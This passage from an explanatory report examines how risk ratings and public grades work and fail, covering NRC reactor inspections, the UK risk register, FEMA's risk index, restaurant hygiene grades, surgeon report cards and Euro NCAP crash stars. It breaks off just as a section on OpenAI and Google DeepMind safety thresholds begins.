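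Inspectors will also document fewer findings of very low significance under new screening rules, in force since 18 May. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (March 2026) puts the total cut in baseline inspection hours at 38%. Engineering inspections, which had averaged 280 hours a year at each plant, will fall the most. Staff proposed a single 175-hour inspection every year, but the commissioners chose to hold it every three years, which averages about 58 hours a year. Weaknesses in how a plant finds and fixes its own problems were central to the Davis-Besse case. The team that checks for them will shrink from four people to two and come every three years instead of every two.

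The NRC's justification is that plants have performed better since 2000 and that some inspections found very little. Few findings can mean that a plant has few faults or, as at Davis-Besse, that inspectors failed to recognise faults. But Morgan Lewis reports that NRC staff also reviewed emergency shutdowns, performance indicators and events that could have led to serious accidents, which depend less on the quality of inspections. In *Staff Requirements* (March 2026), the commissioners ordered a review of the new engineering inspections after two years and allowed staff to increase inspections again if safety declines.

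These changes make the ratings hard to compare over time. If fewer than five reactors are in Column 2 for 2026, the plants may have improved, or the NRC may have stopped counting some of their faults. Outsiders may also find further changes harder to notice. The commissioners have decided that staff can generally revise the process without their approval, and staff may announce a revision in an internal note that the NRC does not always release.

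## National hazard summaries: the UK risk register and the US risk index

The British and American governments both publish summaries of the disasters that might strike their countries, but only the American summary combines the hazards into an overall rating. The UK National Risk Register plots each hazard separately on a risk matrix, so readers can see which hazards worry the government most but not how much danger they add up to. The National Risk Index, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), converts the losses from 18 natural hazards into dollars and adds them up to give each county one rating. Readers have to check the figures for individual hazards to learn whether a county's rating comes from hurricanes or heat.

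### What one point in the UK register stands for

The UK Government published the latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July. It is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists 95 entries, made up of 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. They include floods, terrorist attacks and power cuts, and new entries cover interference in democracy and cyber attacks on the water supply.

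Each entry in the UK risk register describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the hazard after assessors exclude highly unlikely extremes. The river flooding scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The pandemic scenario is an unknown pathogen that makes half the population ill.

Each likelihood in the UK register applies to the scenario described, not to floods or pandemics in general. Suppose a flood as severe as the scenario has a 2% chance and would cost £5 billion, while a smaller flood has a 30% chance and would cost £500 million. The severe flood contributes £100 million of expected loss and the smaller one £150 million. Someone who multiplied the register's likelihood by its impact would miss more than half of the expected loss from flooding.

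Both scales have five levels:

| Score | Likelihood of the scenario | Impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

The likelihood covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious acts, because the government expects malicious threats to change faster. This makes the two groups hard to compare. An attack with a 15% chance over two years scores 4. If the threat stayed constant, its chance over five years would be about 33%, which would score 5.

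Assessors have little data on the frequency of most attacks. An older internal guide, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), told them to look for credible evidence that attackers had the intent and capability, and that the country was vulnerable. Hazards other than attacks generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year to enter the classified assessment. If that threshold still applies, the lowest likelihood band runs from about 0.005% to 0.2% over five years, a 40-fold range.

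### Seven kinds of impact and one score

A flood can drown people, close hospitals and cost money, so assessors have to combine different kinds of harm even for a single hazard. UK assessors consider the impact on seven areas: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. For the 2023 edition, they scored each impact from 0 to 5 and combined the scores into one, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. In the 2026 guide, the government describes the overall impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven areas.

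This is close to the worst-category rule, applied within one hazard. If the scores were averaged, a disaster that scored 5 for human welfare and 1 for everything else would get about 1.6, between minor and limited, even though it might kill thousands of people.

The top score also covers risks of very different severity, because "catastrophic" has no upper limit. A national power outage and a pandemic that infects half of the country both score 5. In 2026 the government raised water supply failure to 5 because further analysis had shown much larger effects on essential services, so a higher score in a new edition can reflect better knowledge of an old danger.

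The register shows some of the uncertainty behind these scores. One of the new entries is a mass IT failure like the global outage of July 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that its likelihood ranges from 1% to over 25% and its impact from moderate to catastrophic. Those ranges cover nine of the matrix's 25 cells, but the summary matrix, which most readers will look at first, shows the IT failure only in the middle cell of those nine.

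### What the public version leaves out

The UK government does not publish some highly sensitive risks. In the 2023 edition, it explained that it had left out information only for specific reasons, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* pointed out that this edition described attacks on the UK and its allies but gave them no likelihood or impact. In the 2026 guide, such attacks have no number and no place on the matrix, so readers can't tell from the public matrix whether the government ranks a war above or below a pandemic.

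Officials can also hide a sensitive risk by plotting it as part of a group. The UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015) explains that officials grouped some risks, such as terrorist attacks on crowded places, so that the matrix would not reveal each one's position. A later edition plotted its various cyber attacks as one point at their average position, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons*. Even a summary that plots hazards separately can therefore contain an average, which can make a severe attack look moderate.

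The UK Government's separate *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 slow-moving risks, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the effects of artificial intelligence. The register covers only emergencies with a beginning and an end, although assessors must consider how these chronic risks make those emergencies worse.

Covid-19 exposed a weakness in the method of assessing each risk by a single worst-case scenario. In the 2017 register, the pandemic influenza scenario had half of the population falling ill and up to 750,000 deaths. The scenario for a new infectious disease had several thousand people ill and up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 was a new infectious disease, but it spread like the influenza scenario and killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. Heather Hallett, who chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic, concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong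 pandemic. She recommended that the government assess a range of scenarios for each risk instead.

*Building resilience*, the Royal Academy of Engineering's review of the classified assessment, also called for more exploration of uncertainty and for transparent assumptions. The 2026 edition partly addresses these criticisms. Its pandemic entry no longer depends on a particular virus, and the government warns that the share of people infected could be higher or lower than half, but planners still get one main scenario.

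A matrix also cannot show that one hazard can set off another. The government describes in words how a national power outage could bring down water, communications and transport in a "domino effect". The House of Lords National Resilience Committee, in *Are we ready?* (2026), found that most British plans still deal with one emergency at a time, not several at once or in sequence.

### Cox's objection to risk matrices

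*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, is the best-known critique of the format. It shows that a matrix can put the smaller of two risks in the higher-rated cell, even if assessors have estimated both correctly.

The simplest matrix has two rows and two columns. Suppose likelihood and impact both run from 0 to 1 and split into "low" and "high" at 0.5. The low-low cell is green, the high-high cell is red and the two mixed cells are amber. A hazard with a likelihood and an impact of 0.49 is green, with an expected loss of 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.51 and an impact of 0.05 is amber, with an expected loss of about 0.026. A manager who deals with amber before green will start with the second hazard, although its expected loss is only about a ninth of the first's.

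Cox's more damaging point was that the errors can be systematic, and not limited to pairs like the one in the example, which sit just either side of a cutoff. If likelihood and impact always add up to 0.75 in a set of hazards, the more likely ones do less harm. A hazard at 0.40 and 0.35 is green with an expected loss of 0.14, and one at 0.60 and 0.15 is amber with an expected loss of 0.09. Every green hazard in the set has a larger expected loss than every amber one. Tossing a coin to choose between a green and an amber hazard would work better than following the colours, and Cox called such a matrix "worse than useless".

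The hazards in national summaries tend to range roughly from likely and moderate to unlikely and terrible. Disasters that are both common and catastrophic are scarce, and officials leave out hazards that are both rare and mild.

The UK bands reduce the problem but don't remove it. Each cutoff for likelihood is five times the one before, so two hazards in the same middle band can differ in likelihood by at most a factor of five. But errors in likelihood and impact can combine. If an impact band also spans a factor of five, a hazard with a 4.9% likelihood and an impact at the top of that band has almost five times the expected loss of one with a 5.1% likelihood and an impact at the bottom, yet it is placed one likelihood band lower.

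People who work with matrices often reply that the main benefit comes from filling them in, and that they don't use them for ranking. Departments have to define a scenario, agree on its consequences and defend their estimates to others, and the finished matrix gives them something to debate. The UK process fits this description fairly well. Panels from industry, charities, universities and local services challenge the assessments, and the government prepares for consequences that many hazards share, such as the loss of essential services. A planner deciding how many emergency generators to buy will learn more from the power-cut scenario than from its rank.

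Expected loss may also be the wrong standard, since a government could reasonably worry more about a rare catastrophe than about frequent small losses with the same average. Neither Cox's arithmetic nor a matrix settles which standard to use.

The reply works only for users who don't rank the risks. But the UK Government's guide tells businesses and emergency planners that the common scales let them "compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions", and Cox's objection still applies to that use. Cox advised using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements built into them. The published ranges and scenarios partly explain those judgements.

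### How FEMA turns 18 hazards into one number

FEMA's National Risk Index estimates losses in dollars instead of using bands. FEMA began work on it in 2016 and released the full version in 2021. Officials read the disaster plans of all 50 states and chose 18 natural hazards, mostly those that appeared in at least half of the plans. They also included some regional hazards, such as tsunamis, and left out dam and levee failures because these are not natural.

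For each hazard, FEMA multiplies three quantities, which FEMA's *Expected Annual Loss* names as exposure, annualized frequency and historic loss ratio. Exposure is the value of what stands in the way of the hazard. Annualized frequency is the expected number of events per year, and the historic loss ratio is the share of the exposed value that a typical event has destroyed. FEMA does this separately for buildings, people and agriculture, and adds up the results:

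Expected annual loss = exposure × annualized frequency × historic loss ratio, summed over the three kinds of loss and the 18 hazards

It then adjusts the total for the people who live there. Zuzak, Mowrer and colleagues (2022), in *The national risk index*, the paper in which FEMA's team set out the method, combine it with scores for social vulnerability and community resilience:

Risk = expected annual loss × social vulnerability ÷ community resilience

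Social vulnerability reflects characteristics such as poverty that make people more likely to suffer in a disaster. Community resilience is a place's ability to prepare, cope and recover, and FEMA measures it with 49 indicators. In the 2023 version of the index, FEMA rescaled the ratio of the two into a multiplier between 0.5 and 2.

An imaginary coastal county with $20 billion of buildings shows how the calculation works. A hurricane hits it once every ten years on average and destroys 1% of the buildings' value, so the expected loss is $20 billion × 0.1 × 0.01, or $20 million a year. Each hurricane also kills one person, which comes to 0.1 deaths a year. To add deaths to building damage, FEMA converts them to dollars. The 2023 version of its index valued each death at $11.6 million, so the 0.1 deaths add about $1.2 million a year. Heatwaves kill one person every two years, and the county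 also has river floods. The other 15 hazards do no damage there.

| Hazard | Buildings | People | Agriculture | Expected annual loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hurricane | $20.0m | $1.2m | $1.0m | $22.2m |
| Heatwave | $0 | $5.8m | $0.2m | $6.0m |
| River flood | $2.0m | $0 | $0.5m | $2.5m |
| Total | $22.0m | $7.0m | $1.7m | $30.7m |

If the county is poorer and less resilient than most, its multiplier might be 1.2, which gives a final value of about $36.8 million. That figure is still in dollars, but it is no longer a forecast of losses.

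Hurricanes make up 72% of the expected loss, even though heat kills five times as many people in this county. If hurricanes turned out to strike once in 20 years instead of once in ten, the total would fall by $11.1 million, whereas eliminating every heatwave and flood would cut it by only $8.5 million. A county official who wanted a better rating would therefore have little reason to open cooling centres, although these might save more lives than stronger roofs.

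### Pricing deaths and ranking places

The dollar value assigned to a death can change which county looks more dangerous. A second imaginary county, inland, loses $10 million in property and two lives in an average year. At $11.6 million per death, its expected loss is $33.2 million, so it ranks above the coastal county at $30.7 million. The first version of FEMA's index used $7.6 million per death, which would put the inland county at $25.2 million, below the coastal county's $28.3 million.

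Prices like these come largely from studies of how much people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying, or how much extra they must be paid to accept a slightly higher risk. Economists disagree about the right figure. A summary that doesn't price deaths must either report them separately or leave them out, and leaving them out has the same effect as pricing them at zero.

Another problem is that counting property in dollars gives more weight to expensive houses. A flood that destroys 100 houses worth $1 million each causes five times the dollar loss of one that destroys 100 houses worth $200,000 each, although the same number of families lose their homes. The families in the cheaper houses may also have less insurance and savings. The adjustment for social vulnerability partly corrects for this, but it adds more judgements to the formula.

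FEMA publishes the National Risk Index mainly as a score and a rating that compare each county with all the others. If expected losses doubled everywhere, every county would keep its rank. A county that halved its flood losses might also keep its rank if the other counties had done the same. The ratings can help officials decide which counties to support first, but they can't show whether the country is getting safer or whether any county is safe enough.

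Large cities also tend to score high because FEMA multiplies by exposure. If a city has 20 times the property of a rural county but gets half as many tornadoes, and each tornado destroys the same share of what it hits, the city's expected tornado loss is ten times the county's. Total expected loss is useful for estimating a national repair bill, but a family choosing where to live would want the risk to one household.

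Missing data can distort the comparison too. FEMA lacks data on several hazards, including drought and wildfire, for some places outside the 48 contiguous states, and marks these as "Insufficient Data". State officials have complained that the index misrepresents sparsely populated areas, where records are patchy.

### The 2026 audit

The most thorough published review of the index is *Disaster Risk* (September 2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional auditor that examined the Davis-Besse case under its former name. GAO compared FEMA's work with international standards for risk assessment and federal rules on information quality, and found that FEMA had partly followed them.

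The auditors were fairly positive about the raw estimates. About 80 technical experts had helped design the method. FEMA officials said they checked their expected losses against documented annual averages and traced odd results back to the original records. FEMA also published its formulas and many of their limitations. For example, its flood loss estimates are based on a $250,000 single-family house with no basement, so they can be too high or too low for a real neighbourhood.

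The auditors' main technical criticism was that FEMA had not consistently tested how much the ratings depend on its own choices, which the OECD and Commission handbook recommends for any composite. Commenters had questioned the equal weights within the social vulnerability measure. FEMA officials replied that the structure of the formula already accounted for each component's importance, but they did not explain why they had never tested that structure.

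In late 2025, FEMA stopped using an index from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to measure social vulnerability and switched to estimates from the Census Bureau. An expert group had found the same estimates unsuitable in 2022, partly because errors might make vulnerable communities look less vulnerable and less vulnerable communities look more so. Officials told the GAO that they made the change to fit the administration's priorities while complying with the law, and that an internal evaluation had found the data suitable.

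FEMA compared the old and new figures and found that more than half of all counties had a different social vulnerability value. It did not calculate how this affected the overall ratings. The effect could be large for some places. If the change moved the imaginary coastal county's multiplier from 1.2 to 0.9, its risk value would fall by a quarter, even though its hurricanes, houses and deaths stayed the same.

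FEMA uses the index to identify "community disaster resilience zones", which a 2022 law directs the president to designate in the places most at risk and most in need. There is less evidence that the index helps local planners. The auditors describe one case in which Maryland used the index's data to find communities with high coastal flood risk and poor transport. But some state emergency officials wrote that the index added little to their planning and that they weren't sure where it fitted in. The auditors spoke to too few people to know how common that view is, but they found that FEMA had published no specific guidance on applying the results to decisions. FEMA had sorted public comments from 2023 into 152 tasks and had completed 14 of them by April 2025.

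In December 2025, FEMA moved the index from its own website into the Resilience Analysis and Planning Tool, a mapping service with more than 100 other layers of data. Users can combine the layers, for instance to see where extreme heat coincides with a large elderly population. Combined layers may suit planners better than the overall rating because they show a particular hazard and the people exposed to it.

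In May 2026, officials said they had no plan to update the index. The Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent, then rejected the recommendation to test the effect of major changes, saying that it had already done a test and that no regular updates were coming. The auditors answered that the published ratings must still meet federal quality standards. The 2022 law also requires a review at least every five years. Some of the inputs are getting old. The farm values come from the 2017 agricultural census, adjusted for inflation, according to FEMA's *Tornado Risk Index Rating, County, National Risk Index* (2025).

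## Public grades for restaurants, surgeons and cars

Restaurant grades, surgeons' report cards and car safety stars are meant for customers and patients as well as officials. Supporters hope that people will avoid the worst performers, and that businesses and doctors will improve to keep their customers and patients. The evidence that public grades change behaviour is fairly good, but the evidence that they make people safer is weaker, partly because a grade can also improve when an inspector overlooks a violation or a surgeon turns away a very sick patient.

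### How violations become a letter

A restaurant inspector in Los Angeles County starts from 100 points and deducts a fixed number for each violation. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, list some deductions from the late 1990s: 5 points for food at the wrong temperature, 3 for evidence of cockroaches and 2 for a dirty toilet. A restaurant with all three problems scored 90, still an A. If it also failed to wash its utensils properly, it lost another 5 points and got a B. Scores in the 70s earned a C, and for scores below 70 the card showed the number instead of a letter. The county closed restaurants that scored below 60 twice in a row or had a severe problem such as an infestation.

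When inspectors add up points in this way, one serious violation can count for less than several trivial ones. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho 2012) reports that San Diego deducted 4 points for failing to heat poultry properly and 1 point for failing to wear a hair restraint. A kitchen whose only violation was undercooking its chicken would score 96 and get an A, while one with 11 one-point violations would score 89 and get a B.

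New York City gives restaurants points for violations. A total of 13 or fewer is an A, 14 to 27 is a B, and 28 or more is a C. A public health hazard that staff fail to correct during the inspection adds 28 points, which is enough for a C, so the city in effect applies the worst-category rule to these violations. The US Public Health Service's 1940 model code was stricter and required a restaurant to pass all 17 inspection items to get an A.

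Officials can also change a restaurant's grade by moving the cutoff, even if its hygiene stays the same. Louisville required 93 points for an A until 2010, then lowered the cutoff to 90 in January 2011 and to 85 that September. After that, a restaurant with 85 points got an A, and one with 84 got a C.

### Los Angeles and the 20% fall in hospital admissions

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county's supervisors voted for grade cards a month later, and from 16 January 1998 inspectors issued one after every inspection. Each city could decide whether to make restaurants display them. Jin and Leslie studied the cards' effects using every inspection from 1996 to 1998, sales-tax records for individual restaurants, and hospital admissions across California.

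Average inspection scores rose from about 75 to 90 over the three years, but much of the rise was unrelated to the cards. In July 1997 the county dropped a subjective part of the inspection, which raised scores by about 8 points, and it changed the criteria again two months after introducing the cards. After allowing for both changes, Jin and Leslie estimated that mandatory display raised scores by 4.4 points, or about 5%. They relied mostly on comparing scores over time, because every restaurant got a card at its next inspection, leaving no ungraded group.

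Their evidence on revenue is stronger because inspectors visited restaurants at random times, so those still waiting for their first card could serve as a comparison group. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't change with its hygiene. With mandatory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. For a restaurant with average sales of about $260,000 a year, the gain from an A was nearly $15,000.

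Customers also responded when San Francisco's hygiene scores appeared on Yelp, a review website. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A warning on the worst restaurants' pages cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one warning became less likely to get another.

Higher scores in Los Angeles could have come from cleaner kitchens or more generous inspectors, so Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions. They compared admissions for digestive illnesses that almost always come from food with admissions for other digestive illnesses, in Los Angeles and in the rest of California. In 1998, food-related admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% elsewhere in the state. Using a statistical model, they estimated that mandatory grade cards reduced these admissions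 by 20%.

The 20% figure became influential. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after the study came out. Officials or commentators cited the finding in support in 61% of the local debates identified in the paper.

### The salmonella outbreak

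Ho and colleagues at first accepted the finding and wanted to build on it with a randomised trial in King County, which includes Seattle. They found that hospital admissions there varied too erratically for them to detect even a 20% effect, and wondered why Los Angeles had been different. So they extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added reports of laboratory-confirmed illnesses.

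The longer record includes one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which peaked in the south of the state around 1994. The main cause appears to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Egg producers responded with testing and vaccination, and infections were already falling when Los Angeles introduced its cards. They also fell in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades:

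| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Orange County |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran Jin and Leslie's model on the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. None of them had changed its grading policy, but the estimated effect was about the same as in Los Angeles.

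They also found a flaw in the model itself. It allowed food-related and other digestive admissions to follow different trends in Los Angeles but assumed a single trend for both everywhere else. Food-related admissions fell by about 17% in both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California, while other digestive admissions rose by 8% or 9% in both, so a proper comparison shows almost no effect. When applied to this comparison, the original model combines the fall and rise in the rest of Southern California into a single fall of about 5%, which makes the fall in Los Angeles look exceptional.

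In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that food-related admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They agreed that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant, but suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have made food safer in the neighbouring counties too. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) reports that Jin and Leslie also accepted that the corrected model's results were more trustworthy.

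The outbreak explains the fall in admissions much better than the cards do. As Handan-Nader and Ho point out, admissions had been falling since 1994, four years before the cards. If the cards had caused the fall, it should have begun in Los Angeles and spread gradually, because inspectors needed months to visit the county's 20,000 or more restaurants. In the model, however, the estimated effects were the same size across Southern California within the first three months.

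The re-analysis removes the evidence for a large health benefit, but it does not prove that there was none. Its main estimate of the effect of mandatory cards on admissions is zero, with a margin of error from roughly an 18% fall to a 22% rise. In a working-paper version, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the better study designs could miss even a substantial effect. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those still stand.

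The King County trial has the strongest design of all these studies. The county introduced its new food safety ratings in a random order, so that places still waiting could be compared with places that already had them. *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias, 2020) reports no appreciable effect on foodborne illness. Advocates have been slow to take account of the newer evidence. CityHealth's *A, B, or C?*, a page that encourages cities to adopt restaurant grades, still cites a 13.1% fall in hospital admissions in Los Angeles.

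### Scores just inside the boundary

After Los Angeles introduced its cards, unusually many restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score for an A. Some owners may have cleaned just enough to get an A. Jin and Leslie thought it more likely that inspectors were ignoring a violation when a restaurant would otherwise have missed an A by a point or two.

Ho examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten other jurisdictions and found an even sharper drop just below the cutoff for an A in San Diego. In their latest inspections, 703 restaurants there scored 90 and only two scored 89. Of 8,941 graded restaurants, eight had a B and none had a C. An inspector told a newspaper in 1980 that some colleagues would give a B for an 89, but added, "I usually warn somebody at that point." Restaurants could also pay for another inspection, and nearly a quarter of those that scored below 90 had an A within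 a day.

New York's records show the same behaviour emerging after the city introduced letter grades in July 2010. Before then, 1,424 inspections ended with 13 points and 1,784 with 14. Afterwards, when 13 was the worst score that still earned an A, 3,923 ended with 13 points and 1,416 with 14.

Customers learned almost nothing from San Diego's restaurant letter grades, although the underlying scores were informative. A restaurant that scored 95 or more had an 80% chance of scoring at least 95 at its next inspection, compared with 47% for a restaurant that scored lower. Customers would have learned more from a card showing the score.

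In New York, by contrast, grades varied, with about 61% of inspected restaurants getting an A each month, but Ho found that a restaurant's score was a poor predictor of how clean it would be at later inspections. In 2009, city auditors had found that some inspectors gave an average of 15 points and others an average of 50, although the city supposedly assigned inspectors at random. Under the grades introduced the next year, 15 points would be a B and 50 a C.

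Ho suspects that New York's complicated criteria are partly to blame. In the city's 2005 guide, two hot dishes at the wrong temperature counted for 8 points and three for 9, and most violations had four or five levels of severity. Inspectors' fatigue may matter too. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* describes research in which inspectors cited about 3% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day.

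In presenting its first year of grading as a success, the city's health department reported that 38% of restaurants with 14 to 27 points at their first inspection got an A when inspectors returned about a month later. Ho notes that random grading could have produced the same result, because 39% of all restaurants got an A at the first inspection.

Restaurants also found ways to avoid showing a bad grade. New York restaurants that missed an A could display a "grade pending" card until a hearing, and most did. Several pizzerias and a bagel shop registered as supermarkets or wholesalers, which the city did not grade. Grades were voluntary in Maricopa County, Arizona, and *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of inspections there led to a grade online.

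Grading can divert attention from the greatest dangers. New York inspectors had to revisit restaurants that had narrowly missed an A to settle their grades, which left less time for the restaurants with the worst records. Ho found no discernible effect of grading on foodborne illness in the city.

### Surgeons who can choose their patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for the hospitals and surgeons that performed coronary bypass operations, which route blood around blocked arteries in the heart. A raw death rate would penalise surgeons who take the sickest patients, so both states adjusted for risk. New York divides a surgeon's actual death rate by the rate expected given the age and health of their patients, then multiplies the result by the state's average death rate.

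Suppose the state's average death rate is 3%. A surgeon operates on 100 patients. The formula predicts five deaths, and four patients die. Her adjusted death rate is 4 ÷ 5 × 3%, or 2.4%. She is then asked to operate on ten more patients who each have a 20% chance of dying, but the formula predicts only 10% because it omits some of what is wrong with them. If she accepts, she can expect two more deaths, while the formula predicts one. Her adjusted rate would rise to 6 ÷ 6 × 3%, or 3%, even if the operation is those patients' best chance of survival.

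Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether surgeons and hospitals responded to this incentive. They used records of elderly patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme, to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. Surgeons can choose whom they operate on, so their results would look better if they chose healthier patients. The study therefore also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, a group that surgeons do not select. It judged how sick patients had been by the hospital care they had received in the previous year.

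After the report cards appeared, the patients who had bypass surgery in the two states were healthier than before, relative to bypass patients elsewhere. Hospitals and patients also became better matched, which was a benefit. But on balance, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

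Surgeons' accounts support the finding about selection. In Schneider and Epstein's (1996) survey of Pennsylvania doctors, 63% of the heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill patients. Hospitals could also improve their ratings by recording more illnesses, which raises the expected death rate. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that the recorded share of New York bypass patients with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% in 1989 to 17.4% in 1991. Some of the increase may have been overdue record-keeping, but lung disease is unlikely to have become that much more common in two years.

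Later studies are more favourable to report cards. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum's *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (2004) found that New York hospitals with unusually high death rates treated about a tenth fewer bypass patients in the year after the state identified them. Their adjusted death rates then improved. Part of that improvement could be luck, because hospitals usually do better after an exceptionally bad year.

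*Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (Kolstad 2013) studied Pennsylvania surgeons who learned from report cards how they compared with their colleagues. The surgeons responded about four times as strongly to this information as to the prospect of losing or gaining patients. A report card might therefore improve surgery even if patients never read it, and a state could get some of this benefit by sending surgeons the results privately.

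Bridgewater and colleagues (2007) found that death rates after bypass surgery in north-west England fell once surgeons' results became public, and that surgeons took on more high-risk patients. The study had no comparison region, so the fall may have had other causes.

These results don't directly contradict one another, since some surgeons may improve while others avoid risky patients. Dranove and colleagues have the best design for judging the overall effect because they included people who never had an operation. But only two states had report cards, the data cover just the first few years, and the Los Angeles case shows how an unrelated regional change can distort this kind of comparison. There is fairly strong evidence that report cards affected the choice of patients in those years. It is unclear whether they still do harm on balance after two decades of better risk adjustment.

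### How Euro NCAP turns crash tests into stars

A car maker can't avoid difficult crash tests, because Euro NCAP sets the same tests for every car. Euro NCAP is an independent European programme that has published safety ratings since 1997. From 2009 to 2025, it gave each car a percentage in four areas: adult occupant protection, child occupant protection, protection of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and "safety assist", which covers technology such as automatic braking and seat-belt reminders.

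Each number of stars required a minimum percentage in every area. The Dacia Sandero Stepway, a cheap family car, got these results in 2021:

| Area | Score | Minimum for five stars | Stars this score would allow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult occupants | 70% | 80% | 4 |
| Child occupants | 72% | 80% | 4 |
| Vulnerable road users | 41% | 60% | 3 |
| Safety assist | 42% | 70% | 2 |

The Sandero got two stars overall because its weakest area set the limit. Averaging the last column would have given it just over three. The minimums stop a manufacturer from making up for poor pedestrian protection with excellent airbags. But a buyer who cares mainly about surviving a crash could wrongly take two stars to mean a flimsy car, when the Sandero protected adults well enough for four. Within each area, Euro NCAP still adds up points, so a good result in one crash test can partly offset a bad one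 in another.

In 2026, Euro NCAP reorganised the scheme around the stages of an accident: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. Each stage has its own score, and a car needs a minimum score in each to earn a given number of stars. The new tests give more weight to how well a car monitors its driver, and they reward physical buttons for important controls such as the horn and indicators. They also check whether rescuers can use electric door handles after a crash. Crash protection now includes the impact tests for adults, children and pedestrians, so buyers who want to know how well a car protects children have to look beyond the four main scores.

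Crash ratings bear some relation to real injuries. Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall (2010) compared Euro NCAP results with crashes in Sweden and found that the risk of fatal injury was 68% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars. The margin of error was 32 percentage points, so the true difference could be much smaller. The risk of serious or fatal injury was 23% lower, with a margin of 8 points. These cars earned their stars under the older rules, mainly for protecting occupants, so the study doesn't show how well today's combined rating predicts injuries. It also doesn't show whether the ratings caused manufacturers to build safer cars.

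Car manufacturers can design for a particular test. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that US insurers fund, introduced a test that crashes the front corner of a car's driver's side into a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened their cars and ratings improved. In 2016, the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all earned its top rating for the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn that rating on the passenger's side. The institute then began to rate the passenger's side too.

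### From five stars to none

Fiat's Punto got five stars from Euro NCAP in 2005. Fiat was still selling much the same car in 2017, when Euro NCAP tested it again and gave it no stars. The Punto scored 51% for adults, 43% for children, 52% for pedestrians and 0% for safety assist. The 0% alone ruled out any stars, because each star level required a minimum score in every area.

The Punto's rating changed mostly because Euro NCAP changed its rules. The five stars of 2005 covered only adult protection, and Euro NCAP rated child and pedestrian protection separately. By 2017 it had introduced harder crash tests and expected technology that few cars had in 2005. A buyer in 2017 could get far better protection from a newer design, but the second rating did not mean that a Punto built in 2005 had become more dangerous in a crash.

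A drop in stars can also reflect a real change in the car. Renault's electric Zoe fell from five stars in 2013 to none in 2021, again under tougher rules. But Renault had also replaced a side airbag that protected the head and chest with one that protected only the chest. The Zoe's 14% for safety assist was too low for even one star, and its 43% for adult protection would have limited it to one star even with a perfect safety assist score.

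Euro NCAP shows the test year beside each rating and now marks old ratings as expired, usually after six years, but advertisers and second-hand dealers may mention only the stars. Even ratings from the same year are comparable only between cars of similar weight, because when a small five-star car collides with a large one, the people in the small car are still more likely to be badly hurt.

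## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: from a scorecard to threshold statements

Unlike carmakers, whose cars Euro NCAP tests and rates, frontier AI developers mostly test and rate their own models. In late 2023, OpenAI adopted a scorecard for four hazards, with an overall rating set by the worst-category rule. It dropped the overall rating in April 2025 and now makes a threshold statement about each of three hazards. Google DeepMind also uses thresholds and sets a warning line below each one.

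### Four categories and four levels

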